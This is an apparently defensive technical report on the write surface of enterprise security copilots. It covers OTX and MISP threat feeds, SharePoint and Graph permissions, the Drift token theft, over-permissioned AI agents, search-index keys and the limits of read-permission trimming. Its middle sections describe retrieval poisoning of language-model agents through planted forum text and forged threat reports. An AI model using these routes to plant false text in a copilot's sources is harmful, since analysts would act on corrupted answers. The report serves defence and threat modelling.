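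Anyone with a free GitHub account can open or comment on issues in a public repository that accepts them, or propose a change to its files through a pull request. The maintainers review the change before accepting it, but the pull request and its discussion are visible immediately. Elastic's connector also copies pull requests, so a stranger's bad change to a public threat-hunting playbook may end up in the index even if the maintainers reject it.

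Maintainers can turn issues off or temporarily restrict who may comment. Only people with access can write to a private repository, but if someone later makes it public, any GitHub user can open an issue.

Crawled web pages have the widest range of writers. An administrator chooses which sites the crawler visits, but whoever runs one of those sites can change what the copilot reads without contacting the company. If the site has a forum or comment section, its visitors can too. If a security researcher stops paying for a blog's domain name, whoever buys the name can publish at an address the crawler still visits.

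### AlienVault OTX

Threat intelligence passes through more steps before it reaches a copilot. AlienVault OTX (Open Threat Exchange), run by the security company LevelBlue, is one of the most open communities for sharing it. LevelBlue's *Open Threat Exchange User Guide* (2024) puts OTX's membership at more than 100,000 people in 140 countries. To join, a person chooses a username and password, gives an email address, and clicks a link in a confirmation message.

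OTX members publish "pulses", each of which describes a threat and lists its indicators, such as hostile internet addresses, domains and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. A member can paste in text or give the address of a blog post, and OTX extracts the indicators. The member then adds a name, a description and tags and presses Submit, and the pulse appears in the activity feed. The guide describes no review between submission and publication. Other members can vote on the pulse, comment or suggest edits only after it appears.

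A customer's security tools receive only the pulses the customer subscribes to, either one at a time or by subscribing to a contributor, which brings in everything that person publishes. All members automatically subscribe to LevelBlue's own pulses. LevelBlue's monitoring product USM Anywhere fetches updates every 15 minutes, and Elastic's *Alienvault OTX Integration* retrieves the indicators from all pulses an account subscribes to. Some integrations bring in more than indicators. ThreatQuotient's *AlienVault OTX Pulse CDF User Guide* also lists adversaries, attack patterns and events, so a false pulse could affect a copilot's answer about who is behind an attack.

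Subscriptions therefore decide how many outsiders can write. If a company subscribes to LevelBlue and twelve other contributors, those thirteen accounts can write through that route, and so can anyone who takes one over. Contributors can add indicators to a pulse after a subscriber has looked at it, so the company is also trusting their future work. If the copilot instead searches all public pulses while it answers, every OTX member can write to it, and any stranger can become a member within minutes.

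LevelBlue makes some distinction between its own pulses and other people's. One built-in alarm rule in USM Anywhere fires for pulses from LevelBlue's account. The rule is a sensible precaution for alarms, but it doesn't restrict what a copilot may retrieve.

OTX also scores internet addresses for reliability, partly by counting reports, so an address with 20 reports ranks above one with 10. Counting helps when the reports are independent, but the guide doesn't explain how OTX treats one person reporting from several accounts.

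*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat et al., 2022) studies the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer project from 2020 that shows what stricter vetting can achieve and its drawbacks. Anyone could join the coalition, which grew to more than 4,000 members. It ran a closed group on OTX and published a blocklist of malicious domains. By July 2020 the organisers had admitted 738 people to the group, of whom 47 contributed anything, and ten of those made 90 percent of the contributions.

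The organisers checked each submitted domain with VirusTotal, which combines results from dozens of security scanners. Domains flagged by at least ten scanners went on the list. Volunteers were supposed to examine those with four to nine flags, and the project dropped those with fewer than four. Only 5.14 percent of the domains from the OTX group passed. The check kept false alarms low, but it also rejected most of what the volunteers submitted, because the project warned only about domains already widely known as malicious.

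A similar check would help a copilot less. Ten scanners can all flag a domain as malicious, but they can't verify a paragraph that attributes an attack to a particular group or recommends a way to contain it.

### MISP communities

MISP is free software for exchanging threat intelligence. An organisation can run its own MISP server and connect it to other organisations' servers, or use an account on someone else's. Each record, called an event, holds the indicators and notes for one incident or campaign.

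Joining the MISP community run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, is harder than joining OTX. According to CIRCL's *MISP*, companies, response teams, trusted security vendors and researchers can request free access, and each organisation needs at least one PGP key for signing and encrypting messages. CIRCL decides who joins, but each organisation's staff then decide what to publish. MISP treats publishing as a separate right. In ServiceNow's *MISP user information*, the permission levels start at read-only, then add managing one's own events, managing the organisation's events and finally publishing the organisation's events.

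Whoever creates an event chooses its audience, which can be their own organisation, the local community, connected communities, all communities, or a sharing group. A sharing group is a list of organisations and, if necessary, servers that may receive the event. Sharing groups protect confidential reports well, but in a group of 40 banks, for example, any bank whose staff can publish to the group can send text to the other 39.

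According to CIRCL's *Synchronization and Sharing*, one server can then push an event to another when somebody publishes it, or the receiving server can pull events, often on a schedule. The audience setting determines how far an event goes. On an ordinary connection between organisations, an event set to "Connected communities" changes to "This community only" on arrival, so the receiving server doesn't push it further. An event set to "All communities" keeps that setting on every server it reaches. A company that connects its server to a single partner may therefore receive reports from organisations it has never heard of.

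The administrator of the receiving server can filter what it pulls by organisation or tag. Allowing only named organisations limits the writers to a known set. This filter should be in place before the first synchronisation, because changing it later doesn't remove copies that have already arrived.

In MISP, someone from another organisation can propose a change to an indicator in an event, and the event's owner accepts or discards it. People can also attach notes and opinions, which have their own audience settings and can also be shared between servers. CIRCL describes a review by the owner for proposals but not for notes. If a copilot reads notes along with events, people other than the event owners can write to what it reads.

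CIRCL advises organisations to review imported material before they use it to detect attacks or pass it on, but MISP doesn't enforce this. Some operators do more of the checking themselves. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *MISP Threat Sharing*, for example, describes the data on Belgium's national server as curated. Elsewhere, members needn't wait until a report is fully vetted and certain before they share it, which Iklody's talk *How to get your community sharing* presents as an important message from CIRCL. This is good advice for analysts, who can treat such a report as tentative, but a language model may repeat its claims without mentioning that they are uncertain.

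### Why false threat reports are hard to catch

Researchers already feed these sources to language models. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), for example, collects OTX pulses to test how well models help defenders. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) write in *AuthRank* that adversaries can easily add false reports to open feeds. They didn't measure how easy this is, but OTX's sign-up process makes the claim plausible.

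They also point out a difficulty peculiar to threat intelligence. A report of a new attack is valuable because nobody else has described the attack yet, so there may be nothing to compare the report with. A forger can copy the usual format and vocabulary, and the index holds few other documents on the same attack that could be retrieved instead.

To counter this, the researchers score each document by how much other documents support it. A language model estimates how far later documents continue what earlier ones discuss, and an algorithm related to Google's PageRank turns these links into a score. The researchers then adjust the score for the document's age and its author's record. The system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs and keeps those with the highest scores. On a public set of questions with planted false documents, this improved accuracy by about 10 to 15 percent.

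They also tested the system on five questions about well-known hacking groups. It answered four correctly. For the fifth, the retriever returned only false documents, and the system gave no answer, which was better than a wrong one. But five questions are very few, and the researchers assumed an attacker who didn't know about the scoring. An attacker who did could publish several reports that support one another.

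### From public forums to an internal index

The best measurements of what ordinary contributors can do come from the open web. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, May 2026) studied three open-source agents that run many web searches and write a report from the results. The 176 test questions covered 11 topics, such as antivirus software, cancelling a subscription and where to eat. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public supplies the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same few pages came up repeatedly for different questions on a topic.

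For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the public-content page that came up most often. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the page's short preview, recommending an invented product or business. The researchers didn't alter the page itself. The table shows the results as percentages.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered text | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
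| Report cited the page | 60.6 | 55.2 | 34.4 |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
| Report named it, counting only runs that retrieved the text | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |

The abstract's range of 38 to 51 percent corresponds to the last row. Across all runs, the planted name appeared in 22 to 37 percent of reports.

The effect persisted when the agents read whole Reddit threads. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic, less than 4 percent of what the agent retrieved. Reports still named the product in 30 to 53 percent of the runs that retrieved the added text. The rate also varied by subject. When the researchers altered only the previews, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45 to 100 percent of reports from runs that retrieved the text, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in no more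 than 30 percent.

Filters did little to help. Detectors for unnatural wording failed because the planted text was more fluent than real forum posts. Blocking the public-content sites removed this route. The average quality score of one agent's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the researchers doubt the score captures everything lost.

Parts of the study's design favoured the attacker. The researchers picked their target pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider would have to approximate by running searches. They didn't test whether moderators would have deleted the posts, and all three agents wrote with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. However, the planted text always came at the end, which worked against the attacker because an agent is more likely to cut off text there. Such attempts also happen outside the laboratory. After a draft of the study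 became public, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements recognised that someone was targeting them and changed their rules.

Zhang and colleagues note that a fixed internal index, unlike the web, usually has known sources and few people who can write to it. That is true of a restricted wiki, but much less true of an index that includes a public mailbox, phishing reports or issues on a public repository, because an outsider can add text to those as easily as to a Reddit thread.

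The retrieval rates don't apply to a company's copilot, because they depend on Google's ranking and on agents that search many times for each question, while a typical copilot searches its index once. An outsider also can't query the copilot to find out which pages it uses, though an employee often can. But a ticket competes with far fewer documents than a web page does. If a company has only two or three documents about a supplier, a new ticket about that supplier has a good chance of being retrieved for the model.

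The steps after retrieval are more likely to be similar, since in both cases a model receives a handful of passages and has to select which to rely on. The percentages apply most directly to copilots that search the web while they answer, because an analyst who asks one about new malware may get an answer based partly on a forum post from that morning.

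## Service accounts, integrations and agents that can write

The stolen-password runbook in the earlier example had 92 human editors, not counting software. A script may update the runbook's contact table every night, and a backup product may be able to replace the whole file with last month's copy. Each program that can change the runbook is another writer, and so is anyone who can control that program.

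### How software gets permission to write

The simplest way to give a program write access is a service account. An administrator creates an account for the program, adds it to a group that can edit, and stores its password where the program can find it. The wiki or ticket system treats the account like any other user, so it appears in the group's member list under a name such as "svc-wiki-sync". Anyone who knows the password can write under that name.

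A program can also use a person's access, which Microsoft calls delegated access. The person signs in to an app, sees which rights it requests and accepts. The app then receives a token, a string that it presents in place of a password. In Microsoft 365, apps reach files, mail and sites through an interface called Microsoft Graph. According to Microsoft, an app with delegated access can't reach anything there that its user can't. If one of the runbook's editors accepts an app that requests Files.ReadWrite.All, the app can edit every file that editor can, including the runbook, but no others.

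An application permission works without a signed-in user. Files.ReadWrite.All, granted as an application permission, lets an app read and write every file in the organisation. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* explains that the app uses its own identity, so no single user's rights limit it. Only a Global Administrator or a Privileged Role Administrator can approve such a permission.

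If *A* is everything the app's permissions allow and *U* is everything its user may do, then

delegated access = *A* ∩ *U*

application access = *A*

Delegated consent lets whoever runs the app use an existing editor's rights. An application permission adds the app as a new writer to every file, without changing anything on the files themselves. Microsoft's description of SharePoint's sharing dialog covers people, groups and links but not applications, so someone who checks the runbook's access there would probably miss the app. Microsoft Entra ID, the directory that holds the organisation's accounts, records the approval.

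Graph permission names make it easier to find apps that can write, because the middle part gives the operation. An app with Files.Read.All can't change a file, but one with "ReadWrite", "Create" or "Manage" in that position belongs in the count. Even a full list of these permissions can miss some writers, since an app can also gain rights by owning a resource or holding an administrative role.

### Every site or only named ones

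Sites.ReadWrite.All, Sites.Manage.All and Sites.FullControl.All are application permissions that let an app change content on every SharePoint site. According to Practical 365's *Restrict App Access to SharePoint Online Sites*, many apps need access to only one site, for example to update a list, and should have Sites.Selected instead.

With Sites.Selected, an administrator's approval doesn't give the app access by itself. Microsoft says somebody must also assign the app a role on a particular site, and the app must present a token that includes the permission.

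| | Sites.FullControl.All | Sites.Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Access right after approval | Every site | None |
| Further step | None | Someone assigns a role on each site |
| Level of access | Full control | Read, write, owner or full control, chosen for each site |
| What a thief gets with the app's secret | Every site | The assigned sites, at the assigned level |

Similar permissions exist for single lists, folders and files, so a company could let the nightly script write to the runbook and nothing else. But the runbook then stops inheriting permissions from its folder. If the team later tightens access to the folder, somebody has to remember to tighten access to the runbook as well.

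Sites.Selected lets an app write to a site only if someone assigns the app a role on that site that includes writing. An app with the "read" role on the security team's site can't write there. The permission has the same name in both cases, so an administrator counting writers has to check each app's role on each site.

Microsoft requires Sites.FullControl.All, a permission that covers every site, to grant a Sites.Selected role, because that role can go as high as full control of a site. Instructions on Microsoft's community site use a second app that holds this permission. If the company leaves the second app in place after setting up the first, anyone who can read the second app's secret can use it to access every site and edit the runbook.

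### The people behind an integration

An integration is a program that moves text or data between two systems. It usually appears on a permission page as one account, but several groups of people can write through it:

- people who can read its password, key or token;
- people who administer it and can change what it copies and where;
- people who can change its code or workflow;
- people who can write in the system it copies from.

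The last group can be by far the largest, and it grows when one integration feeds another. For example, an invented company has a "Report a security problem" form on its public website, and each report opens a ticket. Every evening, a workflow uses a language model to summarise the day's tickets and adds the summary to a wiki page called "Open reports", which the security copilot reads. The table shows who can affect the text of that page, counting each writer once.

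| Where the text can change | Who can change it | New writers | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki page | Analysts with edit rights | 6 | 6 |
| Wiki page | The workflow's service account | 1 | 7 |
| Password store | Administrators who can read the account's password | 3 | 10 |
| Workflow | Developers who can change its code or the model's instructions | 9 | 19 |
| Ticket system | Service desk staff who can edit the tickets | 45 | 64 |
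| Web form | Anyone on the internet | No limit | No limit |

The wiki shows seven writers. The company could name another 57 with some work, but not the rest. People who use the form have less control than the analysts over what reaches the page, because the model's summary may omit some of what they write. Still, a summary is likely to keep a supplier's name or a telephone number, which may be all a fraudster needs. If an analyst had to approve each summary before the workflow posted it, strangers could not get text onto the page by themselves.

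Many businesses have connected Drift, a website chatbot from Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. Drift's *Integration Settings, Mappings, and Errors, Oh My* describes how the chatbot sends leads (potential customers), contacts, chat activity and booked meetings to Salesforce, and attaches conversation transcripts. A visitor who types into the chat window can therefore add text to a company's records without a Salesforce account. If a copilot reads those records, every visitor to the website can write to one of its sources.

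Companies can add more integrations without programming. Zapier, a service for connecting apps, offers a ready-made automation that puts a link to each new Drift conversation on the matching Salesforce record. The employee who turns it on presumably has to give Zapier access to both services, so another company holds a credential that can change the Salesforce record.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

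In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to access the Salesforce data of many Drift customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025), dates the campaign from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

Between March and June, the attackers had got into Salesloft's GitHub account and created guest accounts and workflows, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit association for cloud security. From there they reached Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens that customers had issued to connect Drift to their own services, so they didn't need a flaw in Salesforce. People who could get into another company's code and cloud accounts could therefore reach the customers' records,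 though they wouldn't have appeared on a list of the customers' Salesforce users.

The internet company Cloudflare used Drift to let any website visitor contact it. According to Cloudflare (2025), the attacker first logged in with the stolen credential on 12 August and spent several days learning how the company handled support cases. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the export. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. Salesloft cut the connections on 20 August, but Cloudflare learned of the theft only on 23 August.

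Drift's Salesforce tokens allowed writing as well as reading. SlashID's *Access tokens strike again, the Salesloft Drift breach* (2025) lists the rights that Drift requested. Drift asked to create and edit cases and contacts, including a case's subject and description, and to edit fields in leads, events and tasks. It asked for read access only to accounts, campaigns and sales opportunities. SlashID sells identity security, and a customer may have granted Drift less than it asked for, but Drift needed some write access to add leads and contacts to Salesforce.

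Neither Larsen and colleagues nor Cloudflare reports that the attackers changed any customer records. Both describe attackers searching for passwords and keys, which required only read access. Deleting an export job doesn't show that they edited a case either. The incident is therefore a proven data theft by attackers who could probably also have rewritten support cases at a typical customer. If a copilot had been reading those cases, an altered description could have reached an analyst under the name of a trusted integration.

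Some integrations need much less access. Vanta, a maker of compliance software, needs only read access to accounts, contacts and users for the core features of its Salesforce integration. It needs permission to create and edit leads only if the customer wants it to add them, so a customer who leaves that feature off can connect Vanta without adding a writer.

### AI agents as writers

Companies increasingly want AI agents to add to their documents as well as read them. Campus Technology's *Content Infrastructure, Governance Lag Behind Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) summarises a report by the file-storage company Box, which describes document stores as places where agents read information and write results. Among organisations that considered themselves at the leading edge, 42 percent had connected agents to trusted internal content for many uses, compared with 17 percent of those at an early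 stage. The figures cover connections of any kind, so they don't show how many of these agents can write.

An agent that writes a case note bases it on whatever it has read. If the agent *a* can retrieve the items in *D*(*a*), then everyone in its write surface *W*(*a*) may be able to influence the note:

*E*(note) ⊇ *W*(*a*)

If an agent reads phishing reports and writes a note on each one in the case system, the criminals who sent the emails can effectively write to those notes too. A note is also easier to trust than the original email, because it is a tidy summary from an internal account and may not show that its claims came from a stranger.

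People who give an agent instructions are also writers, and some may have more access through the agent than through their own accounts. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, connections use the creator's credentials by default. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, explains in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that the agent then typically acts with the creator's access, whoever is chatting with it. Suppose one of the runbook's editors builds an agent that can update the runbook and shares the agent with a Teams channel of 300 colleagues. They could all ask it to change a file that most of them can't open, and the runbook's history would presumably show the creator's name.

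Microsoft (2026) lists this kind of set-up among the risks to look for in Copilot Studio, because it can give people rights they shouldn't have and defeat the separation of duties. It recommends restricting credentials that creators supply. Microsoft also gives agents their own identities through Entra Agent ID, and it blocks some high-risk Graph permissions for all of those identities. Many agents don't use them, so the block doesn't cover those agents.

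The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Agents used identities meant for software in 52 percent of their organisations, shared service accounts in 43 percent and the identities of human users in 31 percent, and an organisation could give more than one answer. Sixty-eight percent couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, which would make it hard to tell from a page's history whether a colleague or an agent wrote a paragraph.

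The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) reports that 74 percent of survey respondents said agents often receive more access than they need. Only 18 percent based an agent's access on its own permissions. It was more common to use preset rules, a shared account or the rights of the person making the request.

A later survey of 202 IT and security leaders suggests that many companies underestimate the problem. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94 percent were confident their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 33 percent had done the work to ensure it. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports that the rest relied on broader standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. Alger describes the 33 percent as a share of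 agents, but SecureWorld describes it as a share of the leaders surveyed, which fits a survey of people better. Heads of security were less confident in Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, where 47 percent felt able to identify all the agents in their organisation and 46 percent felt able to control what agents interact with.

These figures come from survey responses. Opsin (2026) instead examined companies' working systems between March 2025 and June 2026. Of the agents given more than the default settings, 60 percent had access to everything available rather than only what their tasks required. Opsin also judged that 60 percent of agents had capabilities beyond their original stated purpose.

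All of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Aembit, which makes access controls for agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and helped write the questions, and the security company Cequence commissioned the survey of 202 leaders. The results agree that excessive access is common, but none of these companies has an obvious reason to find otherwise. More importantly for counting who can write, none of the figures separates agents that can write from agents that can only read, so an organisation has to check each of its agents itself.

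### Programs that write to the index

The methods described so far all change the text in a source. Some accounts can instead change the searchable copy directly, leaving the original wiki page and its history unchanged. An analyst who opened the original page to check an answer would find nothing wrong with it.

Security Copilot can use Azure AI Search through a plugin, and new search services accept API keys by default. According to Microsoft's *Connect to Azure AI Search using keys*, each service has two admin keys, which let anyone who holds one read and write everything, and up to 50 query keys, which only allow reading. Microsoft advises using a query key for any app that only searches. Both kinds are strings of 52 letters and digits and look alike, so whoever fills in the plugin's settings should check which kind they are using.

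Companies can use roles instead of keys. The table, based on Microsoft's description of the built-in roles, shows why the count should include more than the role meant for loading documents.

| Role | Can load documents | Can view the admin keys |
|---|---|---|
| Search Index Data Contributor | Yes | No |
| Search Service Contributor | No | Yes |
| Owner or Contributor | Only through an import wizard | Yes |
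| Search Index Data Reader | No | No |
| Reader | No | No |

While keys are switched on, everyone with a "Yes" in either column can write. The Search Index Data Contributor role covers every index on the service unless an administrator uses a command-line tool to limit it to one, so someone given the role to update the company's product catalogue may also be able to write to the security index. By default, Owners include the administrators of the whole Azure subscription, who may not know the copilot exists.

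Suppose a service has one program and one engineer with the data contributor role, five Owners and four Contributors. Three old scripts use an admin key, and six other people can read that key in the scripts' settings. That makes 20 writers, only two of whom hold the role intended for the job. The company could switch the keys off. Microsoft's *Enable or disable role-based access control in Azure AI Search* explains that the service then refuses data requests that use one, so the scripts and the six people could no longer write. The other 11 would remain, because the Owners could still assign themselves the data contributor role and the Contributors could still change which sources feed the index.

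Programs that load documents may also set who can see them. Microsoft's *Indexing document access control lists (ACLs) using the push REST APIs (preview)* describes how a program can send a document's text together with the users and groups who may read it. The value "all" opens the document to every user. Such a program therefore controls both the document's text and which analysts' answers can draw on it. In the terms used earlier, the program is in *E*(*d*) and can place *d* in *D*(*u*) for any user.

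Connectors that bring outside material into Microsoft 365 Copilot send each item's text along with a list of who may read it. Salesforce, ServiceNow and Confluence can have groups that aren't in Microsoft's directory. According to Microsoft's *Use external groups to manage permissions to Copilot connectors data sources*, the connector should create matching groups and keep their membership up to date. The people who run the connector can therefore affect what an item says, which groups may read it and who belongs to those groups. The software agents that run these connectors in the background need application permissions, because Microsoft doesn't support delegated permissions for them.

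A program that copies documents into an index can have limited access to the source and still be able to change the indexed text. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a system for a customer with highly sensitive documents. The program that copies them has the Sites.Selected permission, so an attacker who took over its SharePoint access could reach only the approved sites. But the program also writes the index, which Sites.Selected doesn't restrict, so anyone who controls the program can change the indexed text without edit rights to any SharePoint file. In the sample code, each index entry holds the text, the allowed users and the allowed groups, but has no field for who can edit the original.

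## Why inheriting read permissions does not limit who can write

Read-permission inheritance (or permission trimming) means copying each item's list of allowed users and groups into the index, or checking that list live, so that a copilot won't answer an analyst's question from a document the analyst couldn't open. Without it, anyone with access to the copilot could ask about a colleague's disciplinary hearing. Inheritance prevents this well, but it keeps a writer's text out of the analyst's answers only if that writer can't write anything the analyst may read.

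### How Azure AI Search filters by reader

Microsoft brought this feature to SharePoint documents in Azure AI Search in November 2025 as a preview. Microsoft's instructions describe five steps for setting it up and running searches.

1. The indexer, the program that copies the documents, reads each file together with its permissions. These pass down from site to library to folder to file, so the indexer works out which users and groups end up with access.
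2. It writes the users' IDs into a field called UserIds and the groups' IDs into a field called GroupIds. If it splits a file into passages, every passage needs its own copy of both lists.
3. When an analyst asks a question, the copilot sends the search service a token that identifies the analyst. The service takes the analyst's ID from the token and looks up the analyst's groups.
4. The service adds a filter to the search, which drops every passage whose lists contain neither the analyst's ID nor any of those groups.
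5. The language model receives the best matches among the passages that remain.

If *G*(*u*) is the set of groups that user *u* belongs to, the filter keeps a document *d* when

*u* ∈ UserIds(*d*) or *G*(*u*) ∩ GroupIds(*d*) ≠ ∅.

A person needs only one match to get access. Microsoft points out that an administrator who puts "none" in the user list doesn't shut out people who match the group list.

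The service also guards against mistakes that would show people documents they aren't allowed to read. According to Microsoft, if it can't look up the analyst's groups, it returns an error instead of partly filtered results. If the copilot omits the analyst's token, the search returns only documents open to everyone. Before November 2025, the same omission returned every document in the index.

However, the lists can go out of date. The indexer detects permission changes on files that have their own permissions, but when a folder's permissions change, it doesn't update the lists for files that inherit them until an administrator requests a refresh. Microsoft's overview of the feature inconsistently lists inherited permissions among those the indexer updates automatically, then states that they need an explicit refresh, so requesting one is safer.

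Both fields hold only IDs. SharePoint also stores a role for each permission entry, which Microsoft lists as read, write or owner. Microsoft's April 2026 sample code leaves the role out, so someone who can rewrite the runbook appears in the same list as someone who can only read it. Copying the role would take little extra code and would give the copilot each item's nominal writers, though not the effective ones.

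The version for Azure Data Lake, a storage service for large collections of files, works the same way. Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata* gives the example of a file at /Oregon/Portland/Data.txt. To read it, a person needs the "execute" right on each folder in its path and the "read" right on the file. The right to write to the file is not used to determine who can read it.

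### Copilot connectors and Amazon Bedrock

A Microsoft 365 Copilot connector sends a reader list with each item. Each entry in the list has three parts, according to Microsoft's *Understand access controls and data security*: whether it grants or denies access, the type of principal, and which principal it is. Microsoft's *acl resource type* lists the types as user, group, external group, everyone, and everyone except guests. None of the three parts specifies whether the access is to read or to edit. If the whole company can read a wiki page, the list may be a single entry that grants access to everyone, whether five people or the whole company can edit the page.

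An item can also include a list of activities people have performed on it, according to Microsoft's *externalItem resource type*. Like a page history, this list would leave out anyone who could edit the item but hasn't.

Administrators choose between two settings, which Microsoft calls "Only people with access to this data source" and "Visible to everyone". According to Microsoft, the narrower setting is the default for Confluence, and the connector checks for changes every 15 minutes. The wider setting lets every employee read every imported page. The answers each employee receives may then draw on text from anyone who can write to any of those pages.

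A fault in the connector can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Microsoft says the Confluence connector honours page restrictions, but Atlassian's *Copilot Connector Exposes Content from Pages with Inherited (Not Explicit) Restrictions* reports that it ignores restrictions inherited from a parent page. Copilot could therefore show people text from pages they couldn't open in Confluence. This is mainly a leak, but it also lets the writers of those pages reach more readers.

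Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, adds a live check. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, its Managed Knowledge Base first filters documents using the reader lists it copied from SharePoint during the last crawl. It then checks with SharePoint whether the user still has access to each remaining document. If someone loses access to a document, Bedrock typically stops returning it to them within about two minutes.

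AWS warns that the feature is "not a security boundary", because Bedrock doesn't verify the user's identity. The customer's own application signs the user in and passes on an email address, and if that address is wrong, Bedrock filters for the wrong person. The live check solves the problem of outdated permission lists, but it checks only whether the user may read the document, so it doesn't help if a contractor rewrote the page that morning.

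### Readers, writers and a worked example

Let *R*(*d*) be the set of principals who may read document *d*. As before, *E*(*d*) is the set of its effective writers. With trimming, the copilot may retrieve for user *u* only the documents that *u* may read, so the write surface becomes

*W*(*u*) = ⋃ *E*(*d*), taken over all *d* with *u* in *R*(*d*).

The union includes every writer of every document that remains after trimming. The table gives an invented example with three documents.

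| Document | Readers | Effective writers |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen password runbook | Analyst, team lead, contractor | Team lead, contractor |
| Ticket about a supplier | Analyst, team lead, service desk agent | Service desk agent, supplier (by email) |
| Disciplinary file | HR manager, HR assistant | HR manager, HR assistant |

Without trimming, all six writers could affect anyone's answers. With trimming, the analyst's copilot can retrieve only the runbook and the ticket, which excludes the two people in HR and leaves four writers: the team lead, the contractor, the service desk agent and the supplier. The contractor can read only the runbook, so the contractor's write surface is two people.

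Suppose the team lead now lets the contractor read the ticket. The contractor's write surface grows from two to four, although nobody has gained any right to edit. In general, if *u* gains the right to read a further set of documents *N*, the new write surface is

*W*′(*u*) = *W*(*u*) ∪ ⋃ *E*(*d*), taken over all *d* in *N*.

This contains everyone who was in *W*(*u*) before. Wider reading rights can therefore enlarge the write surface but never shrink it. The people with the widest reading rights are often the most senior, and their decisions matter most. During a serious incident, a company may let its lead investigator read nearly everything. Nearly everyone who can write anything can then write something the investigator's copilot may use. Removing unneeded reading rights can shrink the write surface, so it is worth doing for this reason as well as for secrecy.

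The formula also shows that trimming keeps a writer out of *W*(*u*) if and only if *u* may not read any document that person can write. The HR assistant in the example stays out only as long as the assistant can't create a ticket that the analyst may read. If every employee in a company can create such tickets, trimming doesn't keep any employee out.

Trimming can even raise the rank of a false passage that the analyst can read. Suppose the model receives the top five passages for a question, and a false one ranks seventh. If the analyst is not allowed to read three of the six above it, the filter removes those three and the false passage moves up to fourth, so the model receives it.

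### Writers who can choose their readers

A document's writers can often change its reader list, *R*(*d*). Anyone who can share the document with the analyst can add the analyst to that list. By default, SharePoint editors can share the files they can edit, so the HR assistant could share a file with the analyst and enter the analyst's write surface the same day.

For an index in Azure AI Search, this takes two steps. First, the assistant uses the sharing dialog to give the analyst access by name. Then, on its next successful run, the indexer detects the changed permissions and adds the analyst's ID to the file's list. A link open to the whole organisation wouldn't work here, because the preview doesn't copy such links. The analyst doesn't have to accept anything or open the file.

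To count the people who could get into the write surface, rather than those already in it, *D*(*u*) has to become a larger set:

*D*⁺(*u*) = all *d* such that *u* is in *R*(*d*), or someone in *E*(*d*) can add *u* to *R*(*d*).

If ordinary employees can create files and share them with any colleague, *D*⁺(*u*) includes a potential document from every employee. A company can narrow this set by letting only owners share, or by connecting the copilot to a few named sites where the security team controls who can add files. The second measure narrows it further because it also excludes new files that people create elsewhere.

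### Whether writers must at least be readers

SharePoint doesn't let people edit a file they can't open, so every editor should also be a reader. If the index held a full list of readers, an administrator could use its length as an upper limit on the number of editors. That limit would be of some use, though it would be loose for a page with 2,000 readers and five editors.

However, the indexed list is incomplete. The preview copies sharing links for specific people, but not links that work for anyone or for everyone in the organisation. In the earlier runbook example, 40 people could edit through an old link in a Teams channel, and that link wouldn't put any of them on the list. Another 22 editors were contractors with guest accounts, which the preview doesn't support.

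These gaps are safe when the list controls who can read, since someone missing from it only gets fewer answers than they are entitled to. But a count of writers based on the list would be too low, because people missing from it can still change the text. For customers who need SharePoint's full permission rules, Microsoft recommends having the search call SharePoint directly instead. This closes the gaps for readers but still doesn't produce a list of editors.

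Outside SharePoint, people can often write to sources they can't read. The supplier in the example can add to the ticket by email but can't open it. A phishing mailbox is the extreme case, because perhaps eight people in the security team can read it while anyone in the world can write to it. An administrator who judges sources by who can read them would class the mailbox as one of the most tightly restricted.

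### The access that copying permissions requires

The indexer needs strong permissions of its own to read SharePoint's permissions. For files in document libraries, Microsoft asks for the application permissions Files.Read.All and either Sites.FullControl.All or Sites.Selected. Amazon Bedrock also needs either Sites.FullControl.All or Sites.Selected for its live check.

A company that grants an app Sites.FullControl.All to control reading also lets that app change every SharePoint site and the documents in it. A copilot that reads only three team sites can use Sites.Selected instead.

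### Confidentiality and integrity

Reader lists protect confidentiality by limiting who may learn something. Writers can threaten integrity, which is whether the text is still what it ought to be. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a design for safer AI agents, labels data for both, listing who may observe the data and which sources influenced it.

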